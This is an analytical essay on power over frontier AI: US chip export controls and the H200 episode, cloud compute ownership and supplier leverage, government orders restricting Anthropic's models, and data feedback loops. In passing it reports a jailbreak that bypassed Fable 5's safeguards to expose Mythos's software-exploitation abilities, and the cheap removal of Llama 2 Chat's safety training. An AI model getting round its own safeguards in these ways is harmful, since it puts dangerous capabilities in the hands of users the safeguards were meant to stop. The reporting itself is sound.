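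The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). At first, a chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections, which were legal and still very useful for training.

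BIS dropped the connection test a year later. It also extended the controls to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate, so that they could not buy the chips through foreign subsidiaries, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, it added a test of performance density, which is the TPP score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), a chip that scores at least 1,600 comes under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. A chip with a score of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres is therefore covered, because its density is 6.7, but a chip with the same score and an area of 800 square millimetres is not, because its density is only 2.5.

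In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls and claimed authority over more foreign-made products (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In January 2025, it required foundries and packaging companies to carry out new checks on their customers. Buchanan now says he would have liked the density test in 2022 and memory controls much earlier. Each delay gave Chinese buyers time to stock up before the restrictions took effect.

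The Trump administration then loosened the controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, then one generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which took effect in January. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. The chips also had to pass through the United States for independent testing, which let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

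Few H200 chips reached China at first. In February Nvidia had a licence to export a small quantity but had earned no revenue from them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but the companies had held off after guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly worried that chips passing through America might contain hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026)).

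Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why. Over twelve months the American government, the Chinese government and Nvidia had each held back the H200. Power over compute can therefore come from a buyer's government refusing delivery as well as from a seller's monopoly.

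### The rule on renting chips abroad

On 16 November 2026, BIS moved to restrict the rental of computing power. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit also applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. The operator of a foreign data centre that already has the chips must get permission if it later starts renting them out in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

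Twelve million TPP is the combined score of about 750 H100s, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes. That is small by frontier standards. Sastry and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If 750 H100s ran at 30 per cent of their maximum speed, they would need almost three years to do the same work:

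$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{750 \times 990 \times 10^{12} \times 0.3} \approx 9 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to adapt or run a model, but not enough to train a frontier one in a reasonable time. It also can't avoid the rule by paying someone else to do the training. A licence is required when a data centre's customer trains or supplies models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

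BIS also expects many shipments to be diverted. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, and a supplier must presume the worst if a data centre will not identify its customers (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

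The rule has two obvious weaknesses. First, it adds up computing power across data centres only if they are linked, so a company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected ones. That would help more with running models than with training them, because training chips must exchange data constantly. Second, a data-centre operator could challenge the rule in court by quoting BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority.

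### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Chinese chip production has grown, but more slowly than the rest of the world's. SMIC's sales rose 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about $3 billion. TSMC's sales rose by $4.3 billion in the same quarter, more than SMIC's total sales. China's three biggest foundries together had 8.5 per cent of the world market, down from a peak of about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026).

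These are sales of all kinds of chip, so a country could lose market share overall while making many more AI chips. More direct but older evidence comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in presenting the controls as effective. Even if Huawei has since doubled its output, it would take about a year and a half to make as many chips as were waiting in Hong Kong.

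Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would fill seven clusters the size of Amazon's. But smuggled chips are probably less useful to a frontier developer than this comparison suggests, because they arrive in scattered batches and without the manufacturer's support.

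Rental seems to have become the larger gap in the controls. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were less than $10 billion a year. The forecast may include sales lost for other reasons, such as the new licences for South-East Asia. Even so, it suggests that data centres serving Chinese customers from abroad were going to buy several times as much computing power as China was buying directly. Until November 2026, then, the controls made it harder for Chinese developers to buy chips than to rent them.

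Some Chinese developers have still complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next generation of models. Executives have reasons to blame shortages for their results, but Lin's description fits a company short of chips. Such a company would cut back on experiments to keep serving its paying customers, and its later models would be weaker as a result.

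I would not read too much into Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s. It seems to suggest that China is not desperate for compute, since a desperate country would presumably take the chips, but the government and the developers want different things.

 

Several large Chinese internet companies had each managed to obtain about 10,000 H200s, so there was demand for the chips. The government was prepared to let its developers run short of chips for a few years if that guaranteed customers for domestic chipmakers.

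### Electricity and the weakest link

Chips need electricity to run, and China has far more of it than the United States. *The Weakest Link*, a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI also needs data and people who can build the systems, so a country's AI is only as strong as its weakest input. A lead in chips alone could therefore prove worthless.

For chips and electricity, the argument can be written as a formula:

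$$C = \min(N \times p,\; W \times e)$$

The computing power a country can use is $C = \min(Np, eW)$, where $N$ is its number of chips, $p$ is the speed of each chip, $W$ is the electric power available for them, and $e$ is the amount of computing a chip does per unit of energy. Increasing the larger of $Np$ and $eW$ does not increase $C$.

American data centres used between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, while Chinese data centres used about 140. But China consumes about twice as much electricity overall, so the share used by its data centres was only about a third of the American share. The group also argues that central planning lets China build power stations and transmission lines faster, whereas American projects wait for permits.

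A shortage of chips, rather than electricity, limits China's computing power for now. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would draw roughly 770 megawatts if they use as much power as H100s. That is about a twentieth of the average load of China's data centres in 2024. More power stations would not give Chinese developers more computing power unless they could also get more chips.

Cheap power makes inferior chips more useful. A chip that needs twice the energy for the same work is a serious handicap only where power is short. If Chinese factories can make enough mediocre chips, the country's electricity supply will start to matter, and the American lead will depend increasingly on how fast the United States can connect data centres to the grid.

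Electricity is a poor tool for shutting out a particular rival, however. A utility can delay one site, but the developer can build in another region or install its own generators. China can apply more useful pressure by restricting the materials needed for chips and power equipment. It processed 99 per cent of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023. In November 2026 its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The threat of losing these materials gives Washington a reason not to use its full power over chips.

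### How long the advantage could last

Export controls may encourage the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. When Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets their money and their engineers' attention. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that US officials approved the H200 partly because they thought managed sales would slow China's move to its own chips, which were becoming good enough for many uses. Nvidia, which stood to profit from the sales, made much the same argument.

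But a Chinese supply chain would need to replace ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix as well as Nvidia, and China's shrinking share of the foundry market suggests that this will take years. The H200 episode also weakens the case for managed sales, because Beijing can protect its chipmakers by turning away American chips. The objection does show that the advantage is temporary, which Buchanan accepts. He told ChinaTalk that the best argument for a lead in computing power is that "it buys us time", and that the United States gets no credit for the lead if it wastes that time.

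Better algorithms could also make the controls matter less, since developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of capability. Suppose an excluded developer has one $k$-th of the leader's compute, and better methods, which both can use, cut the compute needed by a factor of $g$ each year. The excluded developer reaches the leader's present level after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

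years. With a tenth of the compute and a threefold annual improvement, that takes about two years. Sastry and colleagues reply that the leader uses the same improvements and has moved on by then. If its compute is growing faster than the excluded developer's, $k$ rises and the delay gets longer.

This is a good reply if the aim is to stay ahead, but a poor one if the aim is to stop everyone else from getting a particular dangerous ability. Some abilities never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Once someone publishes a model, changing it is also cheap. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

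Chipmakers could also end the shortage by expanding production. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The analyst Lu Hsing-chih expects its annual spending to rise by more than half in 2027, to about $93 billion (UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026)). Demand has kept up so far. Lu expects TSMC's factories to be full by the end of 2026. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rental rule would not reduce the company's total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

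In a chip glut, Nvidia and the cloud providers would lose much of their bargaining power because they could no longer choose among desperate customers. A government could still ban sales to a named country, because a ban depends on being able to exclude buyers, not on scarcity. But the ban would be harder to enforce. The November rule relies on data-centre owners to ask who is renting from them, and owners with empty halls would have a strong reason not to check closely.

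## Who can overrule an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models almost entirely on chips that belong to other companies. Some of those companies build competing models, and some own shares in the developer they supply. Yet they do not tell the two developers what to build, so owning an input is not enough to control AI development. Governments can overrule a developer without owning any of its chips. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

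### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In a separate calculation, Epoch AI put their share at 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent.

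Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have delivered. It then divides them among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Because chips differ in speed, it converts the counts into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

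The result is a rough guide to ownership. Epoch AI counts chips when the maker delivers them, which can be months before they are in use, and it doesn't apply a strict legal test of who owns them. It also assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so Google's quarter share includes chips that Anthropic uses.

In September 2026 the group published a second set of estimates, for the companies that use the chips. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are for the end of 2025.

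| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

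Some of these estimates are much better than others. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling as OpenAI grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave almost the same number, 1.64 million chips.

The main evidence of Anthropic's computing capacity is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had an estimated 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor and had a reason to make Anthropic look short of compute. However, Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests an even smaller fleet. Its spending in 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's, while the memo's estimate of its power capacity was about 75 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the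 difference.

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips Google owns by the share in operation and by the share it thinks DeepMind gets:

$$4.98 \text{ million} \times 0.69 \times 0.46 \approx 1.58 \text{ million}$$

The last factor is largely a guess, plausibly anywhere from a third to two thirds, so OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is uncertain. It is much clearer that a company can be one of the largest users of AI chips while owning almost none.

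This is possible because the owners have many other uses for their chips. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and search and advertising used some of the rest. Meta uses much of its compute to recommend posts and adverts. OpenAI can devote everything it rents to its own models, and it does not have to pay for a data centre before using it. Its capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years.

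A developer inside a large company also depends on that company for computing power. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes how Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes bypasses the formal process and moves computing power to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little went to long-term research. Google also cut the allocation of a team under the researcher Noam Shazeer, who soon left for OpenAI.

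Google can take chips away from DeepMind with an internal decision, but a cloud provider must wait for its contract with OpenAI to end, or break it, to get its chips back. In this respect DeepMind is easier to overrule than OpenAI, even though Google owns almost three times as much compute as OpenAI uses.

### The 2026 shortage

The hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to figures the Journal cites from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, and the H100's dropped from about $3 an hour to a little over $2 between 2023 and 2024.

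Start-ups could once rent a cluster from a cloud provider without a long commitment. Many providers now require contracts of several years and upfront payments, often as high as 30 per cent of the contract's value, and some ask for a guarantor. If a start-up rents 1,000 H100s for three years at $2.50 an hour, the contract is worth about $66 million, so at 30 per cent it would have to pay almost $20 million before training anything.

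Long contracts add a second risk, since the start-up must guess how many customers it will have. If it rents too many chips, the payments could bankrupt it, and if it rents too few, it can't serve the customers it attracts. A long contract helps an established developer that signed before the shortage, because it keeps its chips at the old price while newcomers pay more.

When several customers would pay the asking price, a supplier can also choose among them. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, to ask for computing capacity. Meta debated the request and decided not to supply Anthropic for now. The Journal does not report Meta's reasons. Meta may have wanted to hold back a competitor, or it may have needed the chips itself.

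In May, Anthropic announced that it would lease more than 300 megawatts from another supplier, SpaceX. That is over a fifth of the capacity Anthropic was thought to be using at the end of 2025. The lease was part of a deal worth up to $45 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that, according to SpaceX's prospectus, the payments of $1.25 billion a month run until May 2029 and either side can cancel. Three years of payments at that rate total $45 billion.

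SpaceX was charging Anthropic $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had publicly criticised Anthropic before the deal. He then announced that its senior staff had impressed him and that none of them had "set off my evil detector". This suggests that he considered who the customer was as well as the price. With a right to cancel, SpaceX could end the deal before 2029 if he changed his mind.

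The shortage also forced Anthropic to limit free use of Claude and raise some prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. In a November 2026 survey that the analyst Nick Patience cites, 62 per cent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT. Some of these limits came from the plans customers had chosen, so the survey probably overstates the effect of the shortage.

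### Shares, sales and exclusive terms

Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with chips and invest in it. In April 2026 Amazon committed $25 billion on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. According to InterCapital, Amazon paid $5 billion of the new money upfront, and the other $20 billion depends on milestones. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion under a similar structure, with $10 billion paid upfront.

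An investor that pays in stages can influence what a developer does between payments. How much influence it has depends on the milestones for each payment. A revenue target would encourage Anthropic to sell more, and a target for using Amazon's chips would make it harder for Anthropic to leave Amazon.

Their shares in Anthropic also give Amazon and Google a reason to keep supplying it with compute. Fortune (2026) predicted that both would be among the biggest winners from Anthropic's stock-market listing. If either company deprived Anthropic of compute to help its own models, it would damage an investment worth billions of dollars.

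Many of Anthropic's customers reach it through these same companies. Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of its sales in 2025, according to a draft prospectus described in *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀？* (張, 2026). When Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and then gives Amazon half of the gross margin. If a customer pays $100 and the computing costs $40, Amazon gets $30 on top of the $40.

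Epoch AI had inferred from press reports that only 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from running its models came through cloud providers. The prospectus is probably the better source, since it gives the company's own figure. If that figure is right, a provider that dropped Claude would do much more damage than Epoch AI's estimate suggests, because Anthropic would lose customers as well as chips.

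Exclusive terms leave a developer with no alternative supplier. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. In March 2025, Britain's competition regulator concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal that October, in an agreement that left it with about 27 per cent of OpenAI and committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By 2026 OpenAI was also renting large amounts of computing capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI.

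The two companies renegotiated again in April 2026. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and it used to pass on 20 per cent of the revenue. Under the new terms OpenAI gets none of it, Epoch AI reports. Microsoft can therefore use OpenAI's own models to compete with it for customers, and keep all the revenue. So a supplier can lose its power over where a developer rents computing power and still profit from what the developer builds. Microsoft didn't necessarily get the better deal overall, because it may have made other concessions in return.

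### Why several suppliers weaken each one

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to chips and computing power through 2045, and it warned in its prospectus that it could not back out of most of these commitments. The largest commitments to cloud providers were $121.3 billion to Google, $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $110 billion to Amazon. The SpaceX commitment runs to 2036 and is far above the $45 billion reported earlier. No cloud provider accounts for more than 14 per cent of the total.

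At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's compute. If Amazon had refused to supply them, Anthropic could have lost that half. A developer with five equal suppliers loses only a fifth of its compute when one refuses, even if the others have no spare chips. When negotiating a renewal, each supplier also knows that the developer can survive without it.

Anthropic can switch suppliers more easily than many developers can because it already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. It has also started buying chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to install in data centres that other companies will operate. The operators can still turn off the power, but they can't give Anthropic's chips to another customer.

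Having several suppliers helps a developer less if they all have the same reason to refuse it. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor, and that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from them. The suppliers also depend on many of the same factories. Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) similarly notes that AI products can look varied but rely on the same cloud provider or chipmaker.

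Smaller suppliers have less reason to favour a competing model, but they are more likely to fail. Anthropic warned in its filing that some data-centre operators had a "limited operating history", according to Сизов (2026) in *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion of computing from Nscale depends on financing that nobody has yet found. Together, these amounts make up almost 9 per cent of Anthropic's commitments.

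Suppliers can depend on their customers just as heavily. In early 2026 CoreWeave got about 45 per cent of its revenue from one customer and 20 per cent from another. Epoch AI thinks these were Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave also had large debts to service. Anthropic may have been using well over half of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had left, Amazon would have had to look for other companies willing to adapt their software to an unfamiliar chip.

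OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers are planning around orders from the same few developers, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*. OpenAI buys chips, so he benefits if suppliers worry about demand. If he is right, though, some chipmakers will have chips they cannot sell, and OpenAI and Anthropic will be able to demand better terms.

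Money could also reduce suppliers' power over a developer. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses a case study of the company to conclude that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But about $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within twelve months, so the listing would pay for little more than a year of them. After that, Anthropic will need revenue or new investors.

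### How governments overrule developers

A cloud provider can enforce only its own contracts, and a developer can switch to another provider. Switching does not help the developer against a government, which can restrict a model wherever it runs.

In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under US export controls for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. The underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, stayed in force.

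The Commerce Department used that law on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without a new public rule (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no quick way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

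The government acted after a partner reported a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards and gave users the abilities of Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

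Amazon was therefore Anthropic's supplier, investor, reseller and competitor, and it also made the report that led to the shutdown. Gold's account gives no evidence of a commercial motive, and Amazon presumably lost some sales from the shutdown too. But a supplier that examines a developer's models can trigger government action that the supplier could never take under its own contract.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, with tighter safeguards on Fable.

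By then Anthropic had made several promises, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed in a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company would look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The controls lasted less than three weeks, but the promises have no stated end date, so the government had used a temporary veto to gain a continuing say in what Anthropic releases.

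The government can also put pressure on a developer without a formal ban. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but objected to the process. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Altman accepted the case for extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers". A developer has good reason to treat such a request as an order when it has just seen a competitor lose its best product.

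An executive order from the same month set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. These reviews give officials a chance to demand changes before customers rely on a model, when a delay costs the developer less and attracts less attention.

The government can also put pressure on a developer as a customer. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the June controls. A developer with this label can lose military sales, and military suppliers that use its models may also worry. This pressure is weaker than a ban, because a developer with enough private customers can refuse to change and accept the loss.

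The June order has a legal weakness because foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. The Commerce Department applied similar reasoning to rented chips in November. If a court rejected this reasoning, the government would lose a power it can use within days, though Congress could restore that power.

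Foreign governments may also respond by reducing their dependence on American models. The French president warned that Europe could not build on systems that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite being an ally. Building a frontier model is harder for most countries, but they can already run open-weight models on their own hardware. Many of the best are Chinese, and China could restrict future versions too.

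### Chip owners against developers

Marciniak argues that the companies controlling AI infrastructure exercise a form of "private governance". He sees the most danger when people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. A start-up looking for chips in 2026 often faced all four conditions. Its supplier could set the price, contract length and deposit, and could turn it away without giving a reason.

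OpenAI and Anthropic are in a much stronger position. Google rents chips to Anthropic although Claude competes with Google's Gemini models, and SpaceX does too, although it owns Grok. Both could have used those chips themselves, but presumably rent them out because Anthropic can earn more from them and pays part of the proceeds as rent. That gives Anthropic bargaining power as long as customers want Claude in particular. If customers would accept another model just as readily, a cloud provider could replace Anthropic and lose very little.

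Anthropic's disputes with its suppliers suggest that the suppliers' power has limits. 張 reports that Anthropic complained about how slowly Amazon's engineers added its new features to their cloud service, while the engineers were frustrated that they could not customise Claude more deeply. Amazon owned many of the chips, had invested billions of dollars and handled a large share of the sales, yet it could not get the changes to the model that it wanted.

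On this evidence, chip owners have more power over how fast a leading developer grows and how much of its revenue it keeps than over what it builds. The pace of growth is still a large part of control, and a supplier that delivers chips a year late can slow a developer without giving any instructions about its model.

A supplier's threat not to renew a lease would give it power over a developer's objectives only if the developer could not get compute elsewhere. Anthropic was closer to that position at the end of 2025, when it was short of compute and Amazon supplied about half of its chips. It has since spread its contracts more widely, but much of the capacity it has ordered does not exist yet.

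## Data and who can gather it

A developer with enough chips still needs training data. Data is easy to copy, so holding it gives someone power over rivals only if law or secrecy stops them from copying it and they can't collect data that is just as good. In 2016 the technologist Beau Cronin considered data the scarcest input to AI, and many people still expect control to go to whoever collects the most of it.

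### The user-data loop

The argument that data decides who controls advanced AI usually relies on a feedback loop. People use a product and generate data, the company uses the data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. A rival that starts later has fewer users and less data, so its product is worse and it may never catch up.

In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright call this data-enabled learning and argue that it gives a lasting lead only under demanding conditions. The data has to add a lot to the product's value for customers. TikTok arguably owes its success to its recommendations, while hardly anyone buys a television for its programme suggestions. More data also has to keep adding value. A smart thermostat learns its owner's preferences quickly, so Nest, which sold the first one, now has strong competitors.

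Additional data can stay valuable for longer when rare cases matter. A driver-assistance system might reach 90 per cent accuracy after a moderate number of miles but need far more to reach 99.99 per cent. That last improvement is worth the most because the remaining errors can kill people.

A lead in data shrinks if the data goes out of date, if rivals can buy a substitute, or if they can see the improvement and copy it. The lead also depends on whether the data improves the product for all customers or only for the one who supplied it. When a thermostat learns one household's habits, that household has a reason to stay, but the product is no better for a new customer. Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning* concludes that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and lock customers in less.

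Chatbots meet some of these conditions. All users share one model, so what a developer learns from one user can improve the chatbot for the rest. But rivals can copy part of the improvement by distillation, training their own models on the chatbot's answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop, which Meta has run for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team filtered users' conversations, picked a varied sample and used it to train the next version. It compared each new model with a baseline in a week-long test on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4 per cent on a measure of engagement depth.

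However, users' reactions were noisy. The team tried five signals, including "love" emojis and written feedback, but selected training examples using only whether the user kept talking and whether they gave a thumbs-up. The main training signal came from paid annotators who compared the model's answers. Meta had also improved the model through seven internal versions before releasing it to the public. A competitor without users could hire annotators too, but it would lack millions of real conversations for them to rate. Nie and colleagues did not test a version trained without user data, so their results can't separate the contribution of that data from that of the annotators.

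### Measuring the loop in web search

Economists have measured the loop more directly in web search, where critics have long attributed Google's dominance partly to data. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used internal logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to sample 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of in the previous year. They tracked each term for the next year to see whether people clicked the top result more often as searches for it accumulated.

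The people searching for a term can change over time, which also affects clicks. Someone who searches for a news event on the first day may want to read about it, while someone who searches a month later may only want to check the date. The team therefore counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at the top.

The returns to search data were roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of searches for a term raised its click rate by about the same amount. Going from 1 search to 5,000 raises a term's click rate by an estimated 6.1 percentage points, and going from 300 to 1,900 raises it by an estimated 1.5. If Bing had all of Google's data, its average click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. In a simulation of the US desktop market, giving Bing the data left Google's market share unchanged at 88.9 per cent.

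Search users barely respond to better results. In a field experiment with 2,354 participants, researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. This lowered Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Familiarity mattered much more. Among Google users paid $10 to use Bing for two weeks, a third kept using it when they were free to choose.

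Allcott and colleagues call the data analysis more speculative than the rest of their work. It covers only new search terms, and click rates are a rough measure of quality. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had been a litigation consultant for Google. Even so, data would have to matter many times more than they estimate for data sharing to visibly change Google's market share.

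In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) uses Google Search to argue instead that market power comes increasingly from deciding who will collect data in future, and less from existing data. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android phones. But the experiment suggests that the default is valuable mainly because it keeps people from ever trying Bing, and that the extra data it brings Google adds little to its lead.

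### How much more text improves a model

Most of a language model's training data comes from people who have never used it, so the loop explains little about pre-training. The relevant measure there is how much a model improves when it trains on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their 2022 scaling formula from more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which they trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A token is a word or part of one. In general form, the formula is:

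$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As before, $L$ is the model's error, $N$ its number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the error that scaling cannot remove. $A$ and $B$ are constants, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast the other two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

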